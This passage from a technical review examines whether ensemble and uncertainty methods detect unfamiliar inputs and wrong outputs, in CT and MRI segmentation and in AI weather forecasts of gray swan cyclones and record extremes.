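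The signature did less well in an independent test. It detected all the head scans and most of the liver scans in the 13 challenges, but missed 75% of the COVID-19 scans and 89% of the scans from new CT scanners. Both of these groups show the same organs as the training data, and 14 numbers may be too few to capture the difference.

The histogram method uses no neural network. Vasiliuk and colleagues resample each scan to the same voxel size, cut off extreme brightness values and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. They then compute the share of voxels in each brightness bin and measure the distance from this histogram to the most similar training histogram. Compressing the histogram into fewer numbers first makes the Mahalanobis distance a stable alternative.

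Comparing brightness histograms works well for MRI because MRI brightness has no fixed unit and depends on the scanner and its settings. Different settings change the relative brightness of grey matter, white matter and fluid, and rescaling doesn't undo this. CT brightness is on a standard scale, so chest scans from two scanners can have nearly the same histogram while differing in sharpness or noise. That probably explains why the histogram method missed no scans from the new MRI scanner but missed 88% of those from new CT scanners.

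A histogram also contains no information about location, so shuffling all the voxels would not change it. Because a small object hardly changes it, a histogram would be a poor way to detect the stents that Ou and colleagues found with uncertainty maps.

The fourth method learns from artificial anomalies. The researchers cut a patch from one scan, distort it, paste it into another and train a network to mark the pasted area. The OOD score is the average of the 100 highest anomaly probabilities in the scan, so a small unusual region can raise it even if the rest of the scan looks normal. This method had the lowest average miss rate on CT.

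This detector's weakness is that it depends on how closely a defect resembles the artificial anomalies it was trained on. It missed only 11% of CT scans with simulated damage to a random block, which closely resembles its training task. But it missed 88% of MRI scans with simulated spikes, which affect the whole image and leave no pasted edge to find. When Vasiliuk and colleagues varied the severity of the simulated defects, they found that it mattered less to this detector than the type of defect. Uncertainty methods began to work only at the third of five severity levels, while the histogram worked from the first, where the defects were barely visible.

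### Are the benchmarks too easy?

The histogram method missed no scans in six of the 13 challenges, so a simple change in brightness was enough to identify them. This is expected for the healthy brains, which were scanned without the contrast agent used in training. The result for the glioblastoma scans is more surprising. Vasiliuk and colleagues chose only scans of the same MRI type and from the same scanner model as the training data, yet the histogram still separated them perfectly. A large tumour changes the histogram somewhat, but much of the difference may come from the hospital's settings or how it prepared the files. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may differ in ways they did not identify.

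Easy tests can lead researchers to overestimate a method. In 2022, Frolova and colleagues reported a perfect AUROC for the histogram in most of their tests and concluded that it solved out-of-distribution detection for 3D scans "in the current setting". A year later, the same group found that it missed half the liver scans and most scans from new CT scanners.

The newer studies have similar problems. ZIO distinguished lung cancer from non-cancerous lung tissue with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98, but the cancer slides came from one consortium and the other slides from another, so differences in preparation could have made the two easier to tell apart. The most informative comparisons keep the equipment fixed and change only the disease. One of OpenMIBOOD's tissue sets does this, and even the best detector struggled on it.

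However, easy benchmarks can't explain the ensemble's poor results, because it missed most of these scans despite their obvious difference in brightness. If the benchmarks are too easy, they probably exaggerate the advantage of the histogram and feature-distance methods, but harder benchmarks would be unlikely to improve the results of a lesion-only ensemble.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector *should* respond to the scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues want it to, because small medical datasets make it hard to train networks that work well with new equipment. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan don't, because their tumour network was about equally accurate across manufacturers. They tested their random forest by withholding one type of normal scan at a time from its training. It wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of scans from a withheld manufacturer, but about 43% of normal lung-cancer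 scans made with a withheld group of reconstruction kernels, the filters that determine how sharp a CT image looks. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan attribute this to other differences that accompany the choice of kernel, but a hospital that changed its kernel would get the same false alarms whatever the cause.

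## Does it show which outputs are wrong?

Disagreement between networks reveals wrong outputs better than it reveals unfamiliar inputs, provided it is measured by comparing whole outlines rather than by averaging uncertainty over pixels. It works best for severe errors and is much weaker at separating good outputs from slightly worse ones. It can't reveal a mistake that every network makes.

A clinician who uses an outline to plan radiotherapy needs to know whether the outline is right, so an unfamiliar scan matters only if it causes an error. By this standard, the ensemble's failure to flag healthy brains was harmless, but its failure to flag most scans from new CT scanners was not.

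### Risk and coverage

Failure detection means giving each output a score that predicts how bad it is, so that people can check or discard the worst. An outline's risk, meaning how bad it is, is usually measured as 1 minus its Dice score. A hospital might keep every outline whose uncertainty is below a threshold and send the others to a radiologist. The share it keeps is the coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots the average risk of the kept outlines against coverage for every possible threshold.

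Here are five scans, sorted from least to most uncertain:

| Scan | Dice | Risk | Coverage if this is the last scan kept | Average risk of kept scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.075 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.25 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.225 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.32 |

Sending only scan E to a radiologist lowers the average risk from 0.32 to 0.225. Scan C keeps the average from falling further, because its outline is bad but its uncertainty is lower than scan D's.

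The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the whole curve. For n scans with risks r₁ to rₙ, sorted in the same way, it is

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k

The AURC is the average of the last column, 0.184. A perfect ranking would swap C and D and give 0.154, while random rankings would average 0.32, the risk of the full set. The excess AURC is the difference from the perfect ranking, here 0.03.

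Unlike AUROC, AURC doesn't require a cutoff below which an outline counts as a failure. But better outlines can lower AURC even when the ranking is no better, so comparing two scores fairly requires using the same outlines or the excess AURC.

### Comparing whole outlines

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used AURC to compare many scores on five collections of 3D scans. Four of the test sets included a shift. For example, the heart networks were trained on MRI scans from one manufacturer's scanners and tested on scans from three other manufacturers. The fifth test set, of kidney scans, came from the same source as its training data but included enough difficult cases to produce failures.

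The most successful score was the pairwise Dice score, which is the average Dice score across all ten pairs of outlines from five networks. A low average means that the outlines differ. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) for this and other scores.

| Score | Brain tumours | Heart | Prostate | COVID-19 | Kidney tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.084 |
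| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| One network, average entropy | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble, network that predicts Dice | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.091 |
| One network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.151 |

The first and third rows use the same outlines, so the difference between them comes only from the score. On COVID-19 scans, replacing average entropy with pairwise Dice raised the average Dice of the kept outlines by about 0.09, averaged over all thresholds. On prostate scans, the two scores were almost equal. A network trained to predict the Dice score directly was competitive on three of the five collections but did poorly on the other two, perhaps because it had only 26 prostate scans to learn from.

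The last row shows most directly that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong outputs. The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of unfamiliar scans on most of these collections, but it was never the best at finding bad outlines. On prostate scans it did worse than the entropy of a single network.

As with unfamiliar scans, averaging uncertainty over the whole image works badly, because large objects have more edge where networks can disagree. Suppose two networks each mark 10,000 voxels as tumour in one scan and share 9,600 of them, so they disagree on 800 voxels and their Dice score is 0.96. In a second scan of the same size, each marks 200 voxels and they share only 60, so they disagree on 280 voxels and their Dice score is 0.30. The average disagreement per voxel is almost three times as high in the first scan, although only the second outline is in doubt.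 Pairwise Dice avoids this error because it divides the overlap by the size of the outlined regions.

Zenk and colleagues also tried leaving out the edges, or using the most uncertain small patch instead of the average. Both helped on some collections, but neither matched pairwise Dice on any.

The ranking of the methods hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues measured risk by the distance between the outlines' surfaces instead of by Dice, so the advantage of pairwise Dice doesn't seem to come from sharing a formula with the risk. A more important reservation is that the comparison with entropy changes both the kind of uncertainty and the way of summarising it. Pairwise Dice measures only disagreement between sets of weights, whereas the entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, so some of the improvement may come from the kind of uncertainty measured.

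How the ensemble is trained seems to matter less. Many researchers build the ensemble from the five networks left over from cross-validation, each trained on a different four fifths of the data. *Lost in the Folds* compares such ensembles with ensembles of five networks trained on all the data. When scans were ranked by pairwise Dice, the latter had a lower AURC on three collections, but only by 0.002 to 0.004. On shifted data, neither kind was consistently better.

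### Bad sites and bad outlines

A detector can get a good AURC by recognising the hospitals where most outlines are bad, without recognising the bad outlines themselves. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They trained an ensemble to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one hospital and tested it on 86 scans from five others. The average Dice score was 0.93 at the training hospital and ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 at the others.

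These results also show that unfamiliar equipment predicts errors poorly. Three of the five hospitals placed the receiving coil inside the rectum, which the training hospital did not do. Their average Dice scores were 0.18, 0.63 and 0.89.

With such large differences, pooling all the scans into one ranking can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose an easy site has two scans with Dice scores of 0.92 and 0.80, and a hard site has two with 0.50 and 0.10. A detector that rates both hard-site scans as more uncertain, but ranks the two scans within each site in the wrong order, has a pooled excess AURC of 0.06. Random rankings average 0.20, so the detector appears to work well, even though a radiologist at either site would do better to ignore it.

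Joham and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. A score based on the whole image's brightness and texture had an excess AURC of 0.055 when they pooled the prostate scans, but 0.075 when they ranked each site separately and averaged the results. The table gives within-site results for several scores. They also tested outlines of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, in 320 cases from two unfamiliar datasets.

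| Within-site excess AURC | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice between five networks | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Alignment with reference scans | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Mahalanobis distance, shape of the outline | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Mahalanobis distance, image features at the outline | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis distance, features of the whole image | 0.073 | 0.029 |

The alignment method matches the new scan to each reference scan, warps the predicted outline to match, and scores it by its best fit with a reference outline. This method and the distance methods don't use uncertainty. On the prostate, the ensemble's score of 0.037 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.057) means that the kept outlines had a Dice score 0.037 lower, on average, than a perfect ranking would have given. Its result was not statistically distinguishable from those of the two distance methods that examine the outline.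 On the hippocampus, the ensemble was clearly better than the shape method and slightly better than the one using image features at the outline.

The weakest score in the table is computed from the image without the outline. This fits the other evidence, because such a score can reflect how a site's scans look but not whether a particular outline is correct. The shape method might do less well on tumours, which have no standard shape to compare with.

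Zenk and colleagues pooled their test scans, so methods may have scored well partly by recognising hard sites. That can't explain the results on kidney tumours, where there was no deliberate shift and pairwise Dice still came first. Pooling is also appropriate for a team that must decide which of many hospitals' scans to correct first, because knowing which sites are hard helps with that decision.

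### Errors in generated scans

Generated images need a different test because they contain no outline to compare, but the model that Ou and colleagues studied outlines the aorta's blood channel along with generating each artificial contrast scan. They compared this outline with an expert's outline on the real contrast scan and counted the pixels where the two differed as errors. To check that the model's outlines matched its generated images, they ran three independent segmentation networks on those images. The networks' outlines agreed closely with the model's, with an average Dice score of 0.95.

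On 1,316 slices from 20 Oxford patients, dropout was best at identifying which pixels within the aorta were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.83. HyperDM and repeated sampling both scored about 0.81. The ensemble scored 0.69, and BayesDiff was no better than chance.

Even with an AUROC of 0.83, most of the pixels flagged as uncertain can be correct when errors are rare. Suppose one pixel in ten is wrong and the uncertainties of correct and wrong pixels follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the correct pixels would then flag about 53% of the wrong ones, and more than six in ten flagged pixels would be correct. Averaging uncertainty over small regions shows more reliably where to look for errors. A region's average uncertainty had a rank correlation with its share of wrong pixels of 0.65 for dropout and 0.64 for HyperDM.

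An ensemble may not be needed for this kind of localisation. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* reports that a single network's confidence separated wrong voxels from correct ones around brain tumours with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. Averaging the predictions of three networks raised the AUROC by less than 0.01.

For whole images, the results depended on how low the Dice score had to be to count as a failure. When scores below 0.65 counted as failures, dropout, test-time augmentation, repeated sampling and the ensemble all had AUROCs above 0.9. These stayed above 0.8 until the cutoff reached about 0.85, then fell further. Telling a Dice score of 0.92 from one of 0.88 is probably harder because the difference is only a few pixels at the edge.

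This limits what filtering can achieve when most images are already good. HyperDM was the best method at ranking whole images, yet Ou and colleagues had to discard the most uncertain 95% of them to raise the average Dice score from about 0.90 to about 0.93. Few hospitals would discard that many images for a gain of 0.03.

Dropout also worked on the scans from other hospitals, with AUROCs above 0.8 for nearly every cutoff. The reference outlines for those scans came from a network trained on Oxford data, although people reviewed each one. That network may share some of the generator's weaknesses, which would hide some errors.

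### What a limited amount of review would catch

Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, expressed their results in a way closer to hospital practice. They asked how many failures a radiologist would find by reviewing the most suspicious 20% of brain-tumour outlines. They also proposed a test that needs only one network:

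1. Run the network on the new scan and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel of its internal features. These partly reflect the scanner and its settings.
2. Replace them with the values from a training scan and let the network finish its outline. Repeat this with four training scans.
3. Compare the four new outlines with the original one, using the Dice score. If they differ a lot, the original outline depended heavily on the replaced values.

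The next table averages results over four combinations of training and test data from two collections. An outline counts as a failure if it is among the worst 20% in its test, so a perfect score would identify all the failures and a random score would identify a fifth of them.

| Score | Networks | AUROC | Failures caught by reviewing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | 0.86 | 65% |
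| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Feature replacement | 1 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Feature replacement and entropy | 1 | 0.89 | 67% |

Feature replacement uses a single set of weights, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, but it did about as well as an ensemble of three. The combination with entropy did slightly better, although Le and colleagues chose it using the same data they tested it on, which may exaggerate its lead. The more successful scores all come from changing something and comparing the resulting outlines.

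Every score still left about a third or more of the failures unreviewed. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that a hospital can't determine in advance from a ranking what that share will be.

### Mistakes that all the networks share

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its networks share. Zenk and colleagues found that on some kidney scans, all five networks outlined masses outside the kidneys, and even an additional kidney. Because the networks agreed, these outlines scored as trustworthy on pairwise Dice. Networks with the same design and training data can easily learn the same wrong rule.

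Combining different kinds of program may reduce this risk. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, combined two neural networks with a program that transfers outlines from a library of labelled brains. Disagreement among the three programs flagged gross failures and rose with the severity of motion artefacts. Programs this different should be less likely to make the same mistakes, but they can still all miss a barely visible structure.

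A missed lesion can also have almost no effect on the evaluation. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* describes small secondary tumours that networks tend to miss on unfamiliar scans. Suppose every network outlines the main tumour of 10,000 voxels perfectly and misses a second one of 200 voxels. The networks agree completely and the true Dice score is 0.99, so the uncertainty and the risk are both low, even though the error could change the patient's treatment. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to check an outline, but its absence doesn't rule out a missed tumour.

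## Does a weather model's uncertainty rise in conditions it never saw?

It is unknown whether a weather model's uncertainty reliably rises in conditions it never saw. Researchers have tested how accurately AI models forecast unprecedented weather, but not whether the ensemble's spread, meaning the disagreement among its members, could warn that conditions are unfamiliar. The most direct evidence is discouraging. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, then ran 255 forecasts of a powerful hurricane using five separately trained networks. All 255 wrongly showed the storm weakening at first. AI ensembles do much better on local heat and cold records, but many of those records may resemble weather the models saw elsewhere in the world.

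### Where the spread comes from

The oldest way to make an ensemble is to start each forecast from a slightly different state of the atmosphere, because nobody knows the true state exactly and small errors grow. This works with any AI model, including one that produces only one forecast for each input.

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) perturbed the starting states of three AI weather models, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO. They made 50 starting states per forecast for August 2022, when Pakistan flooded and southern China had a record heatwave. Two of their four methods add smooth random noise. The other two "breed" the perturbation by running the model for six hours from a perturbed and an unperturbed state, rescaling the difference between the results, and using it as the next perturbation.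 After three rounds, the perturbation should resemble the errors that the model amplifies fastest.

The choice of method explained 30–50% of the variation in spread for most variables one day ahead, but less than 10% of the variation in accuracy, which depended almost entirely on the model. One day ahead, the best GraphCast ensemble identified extreme heat in China nearly as well as ECMWF's AI ensemble, with scores of 0.94 and 0.96 on a scale where 0 is no skill and 1 is perfect. For extreme rain in Pakistan, the best score was 0.86, and SFNO's scores stayed below 0.44. The spread over Pakistan was slightly too small compared with the benchmark ensembles. The study did not compare this spread with the spread on ordinary days, so it doesn't show whether the floods raised the spread.

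Each of these ensembles uses one set of weights, and the researchers chose the size of the perturbations after trying several sizes. A large spread therefore shows that the model amplifies small differences in the starting state, which can happen in weather that is well represented in the training data.

The leading AI weather systems of 2025 and 2026 generate their own spread of forecasts. ECMWF's AIFS ENS feeds random noise into its network, and each draw gives another forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model that takes 20 steps to generate every 12 hours of forecast. Its successor, FGN, which Google runs as WeatherNext 2, combines four independently trained networks and gets further ensemble members from learned perturbations within each one (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues,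 2026) compares four AI systems, including U-Cast, which combines Monte Carlo dropout with separately trained networks.

| System | What differs between members | Do the weights differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed FuXi, GraphCast or SFNO | Starting state | No |
| AIFS ENS | Noise fed into the network | No |
| GenCast | Noise at the start of the diffusion process | No |
| WeatherNext 2 | Four trained networks, with perturbations in each | Yes |
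| U-Cast | Dropout patterns and separately trained networks | Yes |

Only the last two systems can express epistemic uncertainty as defined by the variance formula used for scans. Even for WeatherNext 2, the published spread combines disagreement between the four networks with variation within each one. Any estimate of the epistemic part alone would be very rough because there are only four networks.

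Training determines how large the spread is. WeatherNext 2, U-Cast and AIFS ENS learn by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members x₁ to x_M and the observed outcome y, a common version is

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σⱼ≠ₗ |xⱼ − xₗ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between pairs of members, so spread helps an ensemble unless it moves the members too far from the outcome. Over many forecasts, an ensemble does best when its members vary as much as outcomes do in similar situations. GenCast has a different training objective but also learns the range of outcomes from past weather. Neither objective rewards a larger spread in situations that the training data doesn't contain.

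### Good calibration on ordinary days

Forecasters usually check the size of the spread with the spread–skill ratio, which divides the typical spread by the typical error of the ensemble's average forecast. A ratio of 1 means the two match, and a ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident.

Wessel and colleagues found both GenCast and WeatherNext 2 well calibrated for temperature over land in 2022. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a ratio of only 0.65–0.7 at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 after five days. When Wessel and colleagues grouped the forecasts by spread, errors were larger where the spread was larger, in roughly the right proportion, although GenCast was slightly overconfident when its spread was large. This is good evidence that, in a normal year's weather, spread indicates which forecasts are likely to be poor.

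The spread–skill ratio over all days is much less informative about rare situations, because they hardly affect the average. Suppose a model makes forecasts for 1,000 days. On 990 ordinary days, its spread and its typical error are both 1 K. On 10 unprecedented days, the spread is still 1 K but the typical error is 4 K. The mean squared error over all days is (990 × 1 + 10 × 16)/1,000 = 1.15 K², so the spread–skill ratio is 1/√1.15, or 0.93. Most forecasters would accept that figure, although the ratio on the 10 unprecedented days alone is 0.25. Because the spread is the same every day, no threshold on the spread could pick those days out.

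Tropical cyclones are a real but milder case. They cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a global score barely reflects them. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the analysed wind speed among the ensemble members at every grid point around 53 cyclones in 2025. In a calibrated ensemble, every rank is equally common. With GenCast and WeatherNext 2, the analysed wind fell outside the ensemble's range too often at intermediate lead times, and more often above it than below. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had the opposite problem, too much spread.

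These AI systems were nevertheless better at predicting where the storms would go. WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms in that comparison. It was weaker at predicting wind strength. One likely reason is that ERA5, the reconstruction both AI systems were first trained on, has winds that are too weak in cyclones. The predicted intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds. If every ensemble member has the same bias, the disagreement between them can't reveal it.

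Adding ensemble members helps a forecast capture an outcome only if the model gives that outcome a nonzero probability. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose ensembles of up to 1,000 members capture rare events better than the usual 50. If a model gives an outcome a 1% chance, all 50 members will miss it in 61% of forecasts, while all 1,000 will miss it in only about one in 23,000.

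### Splitting spread between observations and model

Aardvark starts from raw observations, whereas most AI weather models start from a map of the atmosphere that a forecasting centre has assembled. An encoder turns satellite, ship, balloon and station data into a gridded state, a processor advances that state day by day, and a decoder predicts conditions at weather stations. In August 2026, Almeida and colleagues used these separate stages to ask how much of the forecast's spread comes from the observations and how much from the model.

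They added learned noise to the encoder and dropout to the processor, then trained both further using the CRPS. For each forecast, they draw the encoder noise seven times and run each resulting state with seven series of dropout patterns, which gives 49 members. They take the variance of the seven group averages, corrected for dropout noise, as the observation part of the uncertainty, and the average variance within the groups as the model part. The nesting is reversed for CT scans, where each group shares a set of weights and the variance *between* groups is epistemic.

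The spread–skill ratio, averaged over six variables, was 1.03 after one day, 0.95 after five and 0.93 after ten. Before the first forecast step, when only the encoder noise contributes, it was 0.60, so the encoder's estimate of the current weather was overconfident. The model part made up 87% of the variance after one day and 96% after ten. The ensemble was less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based one, with a CRPS 71% worse on the first day and 9–17% worse by the tenth.

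To test the split, Almeida and colleagues withheld one type of observation at a time on 24 dates. If the two parts are labelled correctly, losing observations should raise the observation part and leave the model part unchanged. Without the IASI satellite instrument, the most influential source, the observation part rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while the model part changed by at most 10%. Without weather balloons, the least influential source, both parts stayed within about 1% of normal.

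The *total* variance changed by only −3% to +4% when IASI was missing, because the observation part is a small share of it. Someone watching only the total would hardly have noticed the loss of the most important instrument. This is a reason to split the variance into its parts, at least for monitoring the observing system.

But missing data is a common input for this model. Satellites often leave gaps in their coverage, and the researchers removed IASI by entering the same zeros that the encoder receives in an ordinary gap. The gap was unusually large, but the test doesn't show how either part would respond to strange weather or wrong measurements.

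Almeida and colleagues say the split attributes uncertainty to parts of the model and only approximates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They treat the observation share as a minimum and the model share as a maximum. One reason is that the processor was trained on noisy output from the encoder and learned to add spread to make up for the encoder's overconfidence. When they trained the processor on noise-free states instead, the observation share on the first day rose from 14% to 25%. Another reason is that the dropout pattern changes at every daily step, which adds random disturbances during the forecast, whereas a plausible alternative model would keep the same weights throughout.

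The model part of the uncertainty, which comes from dropout, may also rise in unfamiliar weather, but nothing in its construction ensures this. The dropout rate is fixed at 5%, and training adjusted the other weights until the resulting spread matched the errors on weather from 2007 to 2017. Epistemic uncertainty should depend on the amount of training data, but Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rate can't respond to it.

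An earlier version of the work found the opposite balance. In April 2026, Almeida, Otero and Ma reported preliminary results in *Towards Disentangling Predictive Uncertainty in End-to-End AI Weather Forecasts*, using five encoder draws and five dropout runs, and the observation part dominated. The combined spread was only about 82% of the sum of the two parts, which they took as a sign that the parts overlap. This is weak evidence, because the standard deviations of independent sources also combine to less than their sum (71% of it when the two are equal). The reversal between April and August matters more, because it means the split depends heavily on how the researchers train the model and where they insert the noise.

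### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Since a model can't be tested on events that haven't happened, Sun and colleagues in 2025 instead removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that gives one forecast per input. They cut every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, along with the two six-hour steps before it. This removed a quarter of the data, including cyclones of about Category 3 and above. They also trained a control version with the same amount of data removed but all the strong storms kept.

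The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting weights. They tested the networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each storm had 255 forecasts per version.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the control version's forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and every ensemble member stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Results for the other storms were similar, though a few members reached 970 hPa only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down. Sun and colleagues describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

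Their ensemble could express epistemic uncertainty because it included five trained networks. They also shrank the perturbations of the starting states to a tenth of ECMWF's, which probably left the networks as the larger source of disagreement. They plotted the range of the middle half of the forecasts, but did not report whether it was wider than the control version's or how much of it came from differences between the networks. The spread may have risen somewhat, but it was still far too narrow to include what happened, and all the networks were wrong in the same direction.

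Other checks would not have revealed the problem either. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather and on weaker cyclones. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the predicted winds and pressures balanced each other as they do in a real cyclone. They did not near the storm's centre, but this was equally true of the version trained on all the data, which forecast the storms fairly well.

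The experiment also separates an unfamiliar starting state from an unfamiliar outcome. Some forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa. Their input contained a pressure value absent from the network's training data for the tropics, which a simple pressure check would have detected. Other forecasts began a day before that point, when the storm still resembled many weaker ones in the training data. In these forecasts, the networks predicted some strengthening on the first day, but far too little after that. An OOD detector that examines the input might find nothing unusual in such a case.

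*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) suggests that a weather model can forecast an outcome nobody has observed from a nearly ordinary starting state. Hakim and Agrawal used a model that let them trace how each starting value affects the forecast, and searched for small changes that would make Hurricane Fiona more destructive. Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The model was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, so the intensity is uncertain.

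### Unprecedented here, familiar elsewhere

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without strong cyclones in just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions predicted that strong storms in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, though generally less accurately than the version trained on all the data. The networks had apparently learned about such storms from the other oceans. Every version's training data also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from a different source.

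In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and a single-forecast version of AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained many similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues call learning from those storms "translocation", and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain around Dubai.

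These were single forecasts, so there was no ensemble spread to measure. FuXi, which learned from the same reconstruction, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. The three models therefore disagreed considerably about the amount, but it isn't clear whether this was unusual without the same comparison for ordinary storms.

The Dubai storm also shows that comparing a forecast only with the local past can mislead. An alarm triggered by any forecast above the local maximum would have flagged the two good forecasts but not FuXi's poor one. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish regional gray swans, like the Dubai storm, from global ones, which exceed every similar event in the training data. Only the cyclone experiment whose training data had no strong storms from any ocean tested the global kind.

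### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Records provide far more test cases, though most are probably unprecedented only locally. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so one heatwave can contribute thousands. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit.

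Even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would show some of that growth. Suppose the temperature at some place has a variance of 10 K², of which 9 K² is predictable two days ahead, and the predictable and unpredictable parts both follow bell curves. On days that turn out 5 K above normal, the ideal forecast averages 4.5 K above normal, because a little of the warmth is usually unpredictable. On days 10 K above normal it averages 9 K, so the shortfall doubles from 0.5 K to 1 K even though the forecast has no upper limit.

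This argument, which Van Velthoven and colleagues make in general form, doesn't fully explain the physics-based model's advantage, because a single random draw from the same range of outcomes would fall short by the same amount on average. The choice of reference data seems to matter more for temperature. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, all three AI models beat the physics-based forecast on temperature records when measured against ERA5, but lost when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis. For wind, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

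*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities in the same way. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. None of these comparisons measured spread, because each model gives only one forecast. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI models tended to predict records in the same places and times, and conclude that the models make errors on the same events. If so, disagreement between models would be a poor warning of those errors. But models that correctly predict the same records would also agree, so their agreement doesn't show that they share errors.

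Van Velthoven and colleagues then tested AI ensembles on records set in 2022. They scored the probability each system gave to passing the old record, and to passing it by various margins, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes. The scores count every day, so a system loses points for false alarms as well as missed records. In forecasts two days ahead, all four AI systems scored better on heat than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% at the old record and 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it.

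Most of the AI ensembles' gain came from days without unprecedented heat, so it is not strong evidence that they handle such heat well. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage at the old record came from fewer false alarms. On days when heat exceeded the old record by two standard deviations, its full forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. There were only 28 such cases, some probably from the same heatwave. When extreme cold occurred, however, all four AI systems improved on the physics-based ensemble.

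The systems also differed in how often they predicted such extreme heat. WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two thirds as often as it occurred, U-Cast about twice as often, and the physics-based ensemble eight times as often. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast both use several trained networks, so having an epistemic part did not by itself lead to caution or overconfidence. Wessel and colleagues found instead that the physics-based ensemble predicted records too rarely, but they used the operational analysis as their reference and counted all records, including those broken only narrowly.

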